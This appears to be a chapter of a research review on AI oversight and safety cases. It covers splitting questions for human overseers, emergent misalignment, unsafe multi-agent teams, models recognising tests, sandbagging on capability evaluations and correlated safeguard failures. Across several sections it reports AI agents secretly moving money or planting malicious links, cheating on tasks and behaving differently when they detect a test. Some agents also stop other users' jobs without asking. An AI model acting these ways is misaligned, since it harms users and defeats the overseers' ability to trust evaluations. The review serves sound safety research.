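### Subtasks that left out the question

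In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used an AI model, GPT-5-mini, to split questions into subtasks. They chose questions on which the model had low confidence and reported results for 122 of them. The model divided each question into an average of about nine subtasks, answered them and rated its confidence in each answer. People without special expertise then answered the subtasks on which its confidence was below 0.8, and the model combined the subtask answers into a final answer.

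Individual answers produced this way were right about 26% of the time, compared with 28% when people answered the whole questions unaided. The average hides large differences, which the majority answers show more clearly:

| Kind of question | People unaided | With subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that take several lookups | 45% | 55% |
| Understanding a long story | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Extremely hard specialist questions | 0% | 18% |
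| Reasoning puzzles | 28% | 26% |
| Graduate-level science | 50% | 8% |
| Deception, in three sets | 57%, 17% and 100% | 0% in all three |

Questions that take several lookups suit this method because people can search for each fact separately. The gain on long stories is weaker evidence about people, because they received almost none of those subtasks. The final score on those stories matched the model's score without help. The gain on specialist questions came from two correct answers.

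The deception questions were about whether an AI system in a conversation or a record of its actions was behaving deceptively. In one, an AI tutor secretly tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini produced ten subtasks about weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and GPT-5-mini produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payment checks. It answered all 14 confidently, so no person was asked to settle any of them. No subtask in either case addressed whether the AI system was acting suspiciously.

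These failures show that plausible subtasks can omit the original question. Because they came from the splitting step, and there were fewer than 30 deception questions, they don't show that people can't judge deception in parts. Xu and colleagues propose telling the model to include subtasks about the AI system's behaviour. The failures on science questions may be harder to fix, because many of those questions required people to satisfy several constraints at once, for example on a molecule's symmetry, its measured spectrum and the way to synthesise it. In the logic puzzles, the model sometimes translated each statement correctly but included no subtask for the hard part, finding a solution that satisfied them all.

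In a larger follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) addressed the missing question by requiring the model to state the overall objective and explain how each subtask served it. The model could also split unresolved subtasks again. The study involved 416 people and 3,957 questions, which ranged from cultural facts to unsafe plans by AI agents. For each question, the researchers took the most common answer from three people.

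People's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5% with subtasks from Google's Gemini. It rose by 11.5 percentage points on the questions Gemini got right when answering alone, but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the questions Gemini got wrong. People were agreeing with the model more often, whether or not it was right. This improved overall accuracy because the model was right on most questions, but an overseer's job is to catch the cases where it is wrong.

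Splitting may not have caused the drop in accuracy. Shi and colleagues also tested showing people three possible answers from another model, Claude Sonnet, without splitting the question. Accuracy on Sonnet's errors fell by a similar amount, from 36.7% to 20.6%. The subtasks also came with suggested answers. On the questions about cultural facts, the model had already filled in 96% of the answers, so people were mostly reviewing its work. The researchers did not treat the comparisons as measurements of cause and effect. The results are better evidence against showing people a model's answers first than against splitting.

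### Atomic facts and a solver

People and AI models both make mistakes when they combine answers. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) leaves that step to a solver, a program that works out whether logical statements are consistent. Its system checks the record of what an AI agent did. A language model breaks the user's instructions into atomic facts, simple facts that the system can establish one by one from the record. The model also writes rules connecting these facts, and the solver determines whether the agent followed every rule.

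In one example, a user asks for a trip to Paris for at most $800, with a hotel stay that starts on the day of arrival. The agent books a flight for $450 and a hotel for $300. The total is within budget, but the flight arrives on 16 March and the hotel booking starts on 15 March. A model that reads the whole record might miss the one-day difference, but the solver will detect it because it has to compare the two dates.

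The tests used three collections of 2,000, 400 and 200 tasks, and agents built from seven models. *FORMALJUDGE* improved on a language model's overall verdict by an average of 16.6%. A judge with 7 billion parameters detected deception by agents with 72 billion parameters more than 90% of the time. This contrasts with the zero in Xu and colleagues' study, but the deception here mostly meant inventing results after a task had failed, which can leave a definite mismatch to check between the agent's report and the record.

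The score needs some caution because Zhou and colleagues took the correct verdicts from a majority vote of three leading AI models, not from people. A mistake shared by the panel and the new system therefore counted as a success.

The solver's conclusion also depends on the rules it receives, and one rule in the Paris example is wrong. The user wanted the hotel stay to start on the day of arrival, but the rule also allows a later start. A booking from 20 March would pass, leaving the user without a hotel for four nights. The solver would apply the rule correctly, but it doesn't check whether the user's words were translated correctly into the rule.

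### Debates with weaker judges

Recent debate experiments provide less evidence about splitting judgements than their name suggests. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), weaker AI models judged stronger models' answers to 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. In the comparison condition, the stronger model defended its own answer, and the debates added a critic that read the answer and argued for or against it.

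Debate improved the judges' scores by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of five pairs of models, and had no measurable effect for the other two. The score averages performance on correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. Most of the gain came from judges approving fewer wrong answers. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising a correct answer, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. The researchers note that five pairs are too few to establish this as a rule.

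Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and a single independent critique supplied nearly all the benefit. Recursive debate, however, relies on later rounds to narrow a dispute to something the judge can check. These results support having a critic, but they don't show that anyone can settle a hard question by following one disputed step after another.

Limited evidence suggests that working in steps helps the weakest judges. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step and present the judge with a consensus. For the weakest judge, this was 6.3% better than debate on average. For two stronger judges, it was 3.7% and 2.8% worse, perhaps because they could learn from the conflict. These figures come from one pair of advisers.

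Human judges may also behave differently from the weak models that usually stand in for them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with language models, on debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. If the finding in its title holds for other subjects, experiments with model judges may underestimate how much debate would help people.

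### Dividing the experts and not the task

Some questions are too broad for any one expert, and nobody knows how to split them. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) leaves such questions whole and uses experts who can each rule out one answer. For example, a cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but still be sure that it isn't heart disease.

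Suppose each question has K possible answers and there is a specialist for each. The researchers pick a specialist at random and ask whether that specialist's answer is the correct one. If the specialist says no, they record whether the AI system avoided the rejected answer. A system can avoid it and still be wrong, so the share of questions on which it does so, q̂, is higher than its accuracy. The corrected estimate is

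accuracy = (K − 1)q̂ − (K − 2)

With four possible answers, a system that avoids the rejected one 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. Each rejection carries less information than a correct answer would. To estimate an accuracy A as precisely as n correct answers would, researchers need

n × (1 + (K − 2)/A)

rejections, which is nearly four times as many in this example.

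The composition rule here is ordinary averaging, which is valid if the specialists are right and the researchers choose them at random. It measures accuracy across a large set of questions but doesn't establish whether a particular answer is correct. It also needs a list of possible answers that includes the right one. A hospital could use it to compare two diagnostic systems, but a company couldn't use it to decide whether to approve one agent's plan.

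### Which tasks split, and how to find out

Tasks have split well when the answer to each smaller question means the same thing on its own as it does when combined with the others. To find out who won the presidential election in the year a politician was born, one person can look up the year and another the election. Budgets and dates also split well, because arithmetic tells us how to combine the parts. In theory, so do conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence, since a few wrong judgements won't change them. People have had more trouble when the evidence is spread across a whole document, or when a solution has to satisfy several constraints at once. It isn't clear whether checking for deception splits well. An invented file may be easy to check for, but a hidden motive may show only in a long series of actions that each look normal.

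None of these experiments distinguishes a task that can't be split from one that somebody split badly. To do that, researchers could take long documents, programs and records of agents' actions, and plant errors in some of them. They would assign people at random to four groups and allow each group the same total time:

- people who judge the whole item;
- people who judge steps written by a careful expert;
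- people who judge steps written by an AI model that is trying to help;
- people who judge steps written by an AI model that earns a reward for hiding the error.

Nobody would see a model's suggested answers first. The researchers would compare how many errors each group caught at the same rate of false alarms, and repeat the test with one to five levels of splitting. Ought hoped to show that deeper trees let people judge longer texts, up to whole collections of books, but its experiment stopped at two levels.

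If people caught more errors with the expert's steps than with the whole item, and the advantage grew with depth, the factored cognition hypothesis would have good support for that kind of task. If they did worse even with the expert's steps, people should probably judge that kind of task whole. If the expert's steps worked but the hostile model's did not, obfuscation would be the main obstacle, and prover-estimator debate would be worth training on the same material. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theory, if the debaters failed to learn to give correct answers, Alice's average reward would stay below a known level, so researchers could detect the failure even on questions they couldn't answer themselves.

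## Do test results add up to a verdict on the whole system?

Developers can also put an AI system in chosen situations and record what it does. They can't test every situation, so they test subjects, dangers and the steps of a harmful task separately, then infer how the whole system will behave. This inference is sometimes valid, but it often fails because training on one subject can change a model's behaviour on others, and agents that behave well alone can behave worse in a team. Testing the complete system avoids these problems, but ruling out rare failures takes millions of trials, which must be representative of real use.

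### Ruling out an attack by one missing step

Some attacks need a step that the attacker can't manage alone. If an AI model can't manage it either, the model's other abilities don't matter. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, use reasoning of this kind to show how a developer could argue that a model is not capable enough to add unacceptably to the risk of cyberattacks. Several of them worked at what is now the UK AI Security Institute. They divide the problem as follows:

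1. They split the overall risk into domains, such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.
2. They split cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. Testers can examine the conventional ones in advance, while the developer watches for novel ones after release.
3. They split conventional attacks into risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In their example, someone without technical expertise uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure.
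4. For each risk model they choose proxy tasks, which are exercises whose results should track the real ability. One set covers finding weaknesses and another covers exploiting them.
5. They choose test set-ups, such as an AI agent working alone or a person working with the model's help.
6. They compare the scores with those of people at known levels of skill. With the model's help, the non-expert must not reach the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice".

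If the attack needs both finding and exploiting a weakness, the logic is

attack succeeds ⇒ finding succeeds and exploiting succeeds

so a failure at either step means that the attack fails. This is a very economical composition rule, because one result can settle the matter and nobody has to work out how the steps interact.

The rule is valid only if every route to the harm requires the step. Otherwise, the developer needs to find a missing step on each route. Goemans and colleagues want developers to test at least the easiest risk models, reasoning that an AI model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. That is plausible for people, whose skills tend to develop in a familiar order, but an AI model may fail an easy exercise and succeed at a harder one.

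The attacker must also be unable to get the missing step done elsewhere. A model that can't find weaknesses might still help someone who has a tool for finding them. Goemans and colleagues partly allow for this by testing people together with the model, and by asking testers to give the model web access, software for working as an agent and extra training. But outsiders may build a better tool after the tests. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that developers can't see all such improvements, and suggest setting the thresholds low enough to leave a margin.

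A second AI model can supply a missing ability too. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) cites work by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showing that people can combine two models to carry out misuse that neither manages reliably alone. So even if each model's test result is accurate, the conclusion about misuse can be wrong. A developer can't fix this by testing its own model more thoroughly, because the risk of misuse also depends on what other models are available.

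A low score also has to mean that the model can't do the step. If it succeeds in 1% of attempts, 100 independent attempts still give about a 63% chance of at least one success, which is enough for an attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked. The score may also be low because testers gave poor instructions or because the model deliberately did badly. Goemans and colleagues thought in 2024 that models were very unlikely to be capable of such deception. They recommend training the model on successful examples to bring out hidden ability, but acknowledge that this can fail.

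The template relies on several claims that a list is complete. Goemans and colleagues assume some of these without evidence, including the claim that they have identified every important reason a model might underperform. They also warn that abilities can interact, so scores on separate exercises may not reflect what the model can do when it combines its abilities. At the top of the argument, a developer has to show that the risks are acceptable together as well as separately.

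Feakins and colleagues criticise the template's treatment of novel attacks. The template attaches evidence directly to the claim that the system poses no risk of such attacks, without explaining why the evidence supports the claim. The evidence consists of plans to monitor the system, revise the safety case and take the model offline if necessary. These plans could limit the harm from a novel attack, but they don't show that the model can't help with one.

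An inability argument also stops working once a model can do the tasks in the tests. The developer then needs another of the arguments Clymer and colleagues list, such as that the model reliably behaves well, but good behaviour in one subject may not carry over to another.

### Training on code changed answers about everything else

A developer might retrain a model to improve its programming, repeat only the programming tests, and keep the earlier results for medicine, finance and conversation. This saves a lot of work if training in one subject does not affect behaviour in another.

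Betley and colleagues found an exception in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming tasks with insecure code as the answers. Fine-tuning is further training on a comparatively small set of examples. The users in these examples had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them about it. Afterwards the model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it praised dictators and recommended crimes. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

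*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, compared with 6% on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. Another AI model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 on alignment and, to exclude gibberish, at least 50 on coherence.

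Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same kind of insecure code, but changed the requests to ask for it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so insecure code alone did not explain it. The model seems to have learned something from the apparent intention behind the answers.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI also produced the effect outside programming, by training models on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). A developer who retrained a model on one subject and repeated only the tests for that subject would therefore miss the wider change in its behavior.

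Repeating a standard set of tests in every subject may not be enough either. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, as might happen if a few bad examples slipped into a large training set. The models appeared almost fully aligned on the usual questions. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, and the later GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%.

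The researchers then asked the same questions but told the models to format the answers as Python strings, which resembled the programming examples. With 20% insecure code in the training data, misaligned answers rose to 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers about being bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

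These models had learned to behave badly in contexts that no tester would think to treat as a separate category. Betley and colleagues' security-course control had a similar problem. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on that data became misaligned when test questions included cues from the training requests.

An overall score can hide differences in how models misbehave. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They used 3,202 test items and excluded any on the same subject as the training data. Models with nearly the same overall rate of bad behaviour often misbehaved in very different ways. A company that tested only for deception could approve a model that had become much more willing to give dangerous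 advice.

### A few directions behind the change

Behaviour that doesn't separate by subject might still separate in another way. Wang and colleagues examined GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder. They found ten directions, out of 2.1 million in the autoencoder's dictionary, that most strongly controlled emergent misalignment.

The most effective feature, which the researchers called "toxic persona", was active on text by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the retrained models. Changes in its activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones across the training subjects in the study.

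Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text. A malicious character would give bad advice about cars, so training the model on such advice strengthens that character, along with its other habits. If this is right, a developer who retrains a model might learn more by monitoring a few internal directions than by repeating tests on every subject, just as one thermometer per room was enough in Simon's building.

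The internal measurement sometimes gave an earlier warning than the test questions. The toxic-persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the model still scored zero for misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing in 5% insecure code caused misbehaviour when the test prompts resembled the training data. The feature may therefore have detected a problem that the usual questions missed, but this evidence is only suggestive because the two teams mixed their data differently.

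Other researchers have since found similar controls in open models:

- Nadaf identified a small set of directions in a model with 14 billion parameters before any harmful training. Blocking them throughout the training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. Adding the same directions to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.
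- Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four models. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, or returned misaligned models almost to normal.
- Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, restored the original outputs of five attention heads in each of three retrained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model. Misalignment fell from 50.7% to 12.5% after training on financial advice, but only from 38.9% to 22.9% after training on medical advice. They used nine test prompts.

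These results are good evidence that a few directions strongly influence emergent misalignment, but they don't show that developers can remove the bad behaviour cleanly. Nadaf's intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow habit the training was supposed to teach, and editing the weights after training did not remove the misalignment.

There is also some doubt about how easily further training repairs the damage. Wang and colleagues nearly eliminated GPT-4o's misalignment with just 120 examples of secure code, judging by questions similar to those Betley and colleagues had used. Dubiński and colleagues trained misaligned models on up to 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations, and the models still misbehaved when prompts contained code-related cues. Other kinds of good examples might work better, but the result shows that a model can do well on the usual questions and still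 be misaligned.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical. Its experiments produced misalignment, but small changes to the training data had a large effect. Models at first seemed to recover almost immediately, largely because the training answers differed in length. The evidence for stable internal signs of misalignment was limited.

Wang and colleagues point out that their case was easy because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for, could detect it with a simple test and were comparing a model before and after a short period of training. Even if the internal signs prove stable, developers would need to find the directions behind faults that nobody has seen yet before these signs could replace tests across many subjects.

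### Good agents, worse teams

Companies are beginning to give large projects to teams of AI agents. Checking these teams would take less work if their safety followed from tests of the underlying model. Srinivasan and colleagues tested whether it does, using five Claude models from Anthropic. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500, but a missed case is fatal.

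The instructions required a program that would catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both goals on the test set. It contained 100 patients, of whom 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average cost to $1,445. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught, so it mainly shows which goal the agents favoured.

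The researchers compared a single agent with a team of a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The manager divided the program into eight modules, one for each programmer, and the programmers could not message each other. A second task was to build a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation. Its safety score was the share of the top 50 articles that were not misinformation. The table shows the difference between the team's average safety score and the single agent's, in percentage points.

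| Model | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 | −12 to −17 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 to −17 |
| Opus 4.1 | −5 | −12 to −17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −12 to −17 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. So a tester couldn't have predicted a team's score from tests of a single agent, or from the same team's score on a different task.

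The team agents mostly kept to their own assignments. Compared with single agents, they were less likely to test the complete program, notice that it missed sick patients or try to fix it. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, though the link was weaker for the news recommender. No module's contract mentioned missed sepsis cases, so a programmer could fulfil its own contract even if the complete program missed them.

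Asking agents to review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider safety. Making one programmer responsible for the whole program's safety and having the manager write a safety specification for everyone worked better. With both measures, the teams did about as well as single agents on the sepsis task, but the Opus 4.6 team was still 8 points behind on the news task. The experiments covered only Claude models, and the single agent's choice is not necessarily the right one.

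Teams can also do worse when each agent works for a different person. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared such teams with a single coordinating agent that served everyone, using 77 scenarios in four settings. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result. A team whose members could message each other achieved 30%, and a team without messages achieved 7%.

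Agents in larger teams were less likely to act. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, 82% of agents in four-member teams took some action, compared with 25% in teams of sixteen. Some models' agents also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking. A group could do badly without any agent doing anything forbidden, because an agent that waits for others to act can look reasonable on its own.

A coordinator has an advantage because it receives everyone's requests, but missing information does not explain all the failures. In a simulated clinic, patients' agents competed for appointments in a full calendar. When a request failed in the scenarios where facts arrived over several calls, the Opus 5 agent handling it had all the necessary facts by its last action in 57% of cases. Stricter booking instructions raised the team's success rate across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the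 coordinator's 84.3%. So a team's poor result may come from its instructions rather than a permanent limitation of the model.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) gives a clear example of why individual tests can't settle the question. Groups of nine agents shared resources for eight jobs, and the researchers put a number in each agent's prompt. In one condition, all nine agents in a group received the same number, while in the other they received different numbers. Both conditions used the same full set of prompts and differed only in how the prompts were grouped.

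With a model called Sol, the agents chose option A almost equally often in the two conditions, 160 and 158 times out of 216. But nine groups completed all eight jobs when their members had different numbers, and none did when the members shared a number. A tester who examined the agents one at a time would have seen practically the same behaviour in both conditions and missed the difference in group results, which depended on how the agents' choices coincided.

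### How many clean trials are enough

To avoid combining results about parts, a tester can run the complete system and count its failures, as a carmaker does when it counts crashes without asking which part of an end-to-end network steered. Suppose each trial has the same probability p of failure and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

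(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. For a thousand trials, that limit is 0.3%. If the true rate were at that limit, the next thousand trials would contain three failures on average.

The same calculation explains why carmakers find it hard to demonstrate safety by driving. Smith (2018), in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, quotes a report by the research organisation RAND. American drivers had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, they would have to drive

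3 ÷ (1.09/100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. One death would not prove that the cars were worse than people, but it would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

More frequent harms are much easier to measure. RAND gives a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a system matches it. Waymo's fleet has driven over 200 million miles, which is enough to measure injuries but still less than the mileage RAND gives for deaths.

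For an AI agent, showing that a catastrophic action happens in no more than one task in a million takes about 3 million trials without one. Software is easier to test than cars in one respect, because many copies can run at once. If each task takes ten minutes, a thousand copies can finish in three weeks. Finding 3 million different tasks that resemble real work is harder. Running a thousand tasks 3,000 times each would reveal a lot about those tasks but very little about others, so the trials would not be independent in the sense the formula requires.

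Somebody also has to recognise the failures. If the checkers notice only a fraction s of them, a clean record shows only that p × s is below 3/n, so the limit becomes

p ≈ 3/(n × s)

A checker who notices one failure in ten needs 30 million trials to support the one-in-a-million claim. For tasks whose results people can't judge well, the share of failures they notice may be both low and unknown.

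A failure rate of one in a million may also be too high, because a company whose agents complete 100 million tasks a day would expect up to 100 such failures daily. Testing the whole system works well for failures that are fairly common, easy to notice and not too harmful to allow while testing, but it is a poor way to rule out catastrophes.

### Updates and new uses

The 3/n limit applies only to the system that went through the trials. If the developer updates the model, someone has to either show that the update did not increase the failure rate or restart the trial count from zero. Emergent misalignment shows that it isn't safe to check only the behaviour the developer meant to change.

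A model that never changes can still become less safe when people use it differently. Its overall failure rate is

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

where w₁ is the share of tasks of the first kind and p₁ is the failure rate on that kind. This is a valid way to combine tests of separate kinds of task, provided that the list is complete and the shares match real use.

Dubiński and colleagues' models show how much the share of each question type can matter. Suppose GPT-4o, trained with 20% insecure code, gives misaligned answers to 0.4% of ordinary questions and 22.3% of questions that ask for a Python string. If the tests contain only ordinary questions, the measured rate is 0.4%. If a company builds a product in which a tenth of the questions ask for a Python string, the rate rises to about 2.6%. Testing more ordinary questions would make the 0.4% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to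 the product's rate.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each company's family of closed models, the newest scored highest.

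Models may also recognise tests without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers could distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts using the internal activity of all six models they studied. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which web research test it was taking and decrypted the answers, which plainly spoiled the result.

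Evidence is mixed on whether models that can recognise a test behave differently because of it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which changing a model's awareness of tests changed its safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. It also cites a study of open reasoning models in which adding or removing statements about being in a test had little effect on their answers.

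In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. The situations were long tasks in which an agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide what to do. Surprisingly, all six models did worse in the tests. Telling them that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them what the test was for substantially raised or lowered their performance, depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

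Hsu and Arnesen found the largest gaps in the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. For example, a model might treat an obstacle as a puzzle to solve when the test checks whether it respects the obstacle. This suggests that some tests overstate the danger, but developers can't assume that for every model.

A small experiment with a newer model points the other way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. A model that behaves better when told it is being tested is what testers most fear, but the experiment covers a single task, and peralice describes the work as very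 tentative.

Anthropic's audits suggest that awareness of being tested affects choices more often in its newest models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), another LessWrong post, quotes the company's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit records, a judge found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The figures for three other recent models were between 32% and 36%. The post complains that Anthropic hardly estimated how the model's behaviour changed, so readers can't tell whether to trust the audit more or less.

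The damage to the 3/n limit depends on how often the model recognises a test. Suppose it recognises a fraction r of the trials and always behaves well in those. Only the other trials can reveal how it behaves in real use, so the limit on its failure rate there is

p ≈ 3/(n × (1 − r))

If the model recognises 90% of the tests, 3 million clean trials count as only 300,000. If it recognises all of them, no number of trials gives any limit. Testers usually don't know r, and the tests the model doesn't recognise may not be typical of real use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

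OpenAI has begun tracking the difference between its models' behaviour in tests and in real use. For fairly common failures, this comparison can show how far to trust a test and whether to adjust its results up or down. Rare failures may not appear in either set of records. To establish a one-in-a-million rate this way, a company would need millions of records from real use, which it can collect only after releasing the system.

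## Do the lines of evidence in a safety case fail independently?

Testing can't rule out rare catastrophes, so developers surround a model with several safeguards and gather several kinds of evidence that it is safe. If the safeguards and lines of evidence fail for unrelated reasons, a few imperfect ones can give very strong protection. In experiments, however, both people and AI models have tended to make mistakes on the same cases. Leaving this out of a safety case can lead developers to underestimate a risk by a factor of thousands, even if every finding in the case is correct.

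### Claims that must all hold and safeguards that back each other up

A safety case splits its main claim into subclaims until each one rests on evidence. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use "argument" to mean the reasoning that connects the evidence and subclaims to the claim they support.

Often every subclaim in a safety case must hold. A car stops for a pedestrian only if the camera works, the network recognises the pedestrian and the brakes respond. Other parts of a case describe safeguards that back each other up, so only one needs to succeed. If an AI agent tries to send stolen data to an outside server, a monitor may catch the attempt, a network rule may block it, or the server's owner may report it.

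Suppose there are three parts, each with a 1% chance of failing. The chance that the whole arrangement fails depends on how the failures are related:

| Arrangement | Failures are independent | Failures always coincide | Failures never coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three must hold | 2.97% | 1% | 3% |
| One of the three must hold | 0.0001% | 1% | 0% |

When every claim must hold, adding up the claims' chances of failure gives a safe upper limit on the chance that any of them fails, as it did for the car's two modules. When safeguards back each other up, developers multiply their chances of failure to get a much lower figure, which is too low by a factor of 10,000 if the failures coincide. Multiplying carries the same risk when several studies support one claim, because a problem with the claim goes unnoticed only if every study misses it.

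Engineers often draw safety cases as diagrams that connect each piece of evidence to the claim it supports. Feakins and colleagues mention Goal Structuring Notation as a common format. But two distant branches can depend on the same unstated assumption without any line in the diagram connecting them.

### Shared causes in cars and software

Under ISO 26262, the car safety standard, engineers can't assume that two safeguards are independent. The standard grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers can assign a level D requirement to two elements and develop each to level B, which is much cheaper, but only if each element can meet the requirement by itself and they show that the two are sufficiently independent. For example, an emergency braking system might have a radar channel and a camera channel, either of which can apply the brakes. The engineers look for common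 causes of failure, such as a shared power supply, and for faults in one channel that could disable the other. Running the same software in both channels doesn't normally count as independence, because both copies contain the same design mistakes.

This analysis is manageable for wiring and power supplies but much harder for two neural networks trained on similar footage, because nobody can list the pedestrians that both would miss.

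In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether people who work separately avoid making the same mistakes. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification, without working together. The program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million new cases and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

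Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on slightly less than 1% of the cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, when only about 130 would have been expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. In two of the 1,255 cases, eight programs failed together. The test statistic was about 100, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

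The students had found the same parts of the problem difficult, such as the angle formed by three points on a straight line, though they had not copied each other.

Using several programs still helped. A single program failed on an average of about 700 cases in a million. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that a majority vote among three randomly chosen programs would have failed on about 37, about a nineteenth as many as a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one case in a million.

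The experiment used students and one small problem, so the 19 is weak evidence about other software. But the experiment shows that separate development does not guarantee independent failures. Bloomfield and Rushby take a similar view of AI components. They have little doubt that adding a second, differently designed one makes a system more reliable, but they say it is very difficult to work out by how much. They therefore expect the second component to improve safety more than it improves confidence in the safety case.

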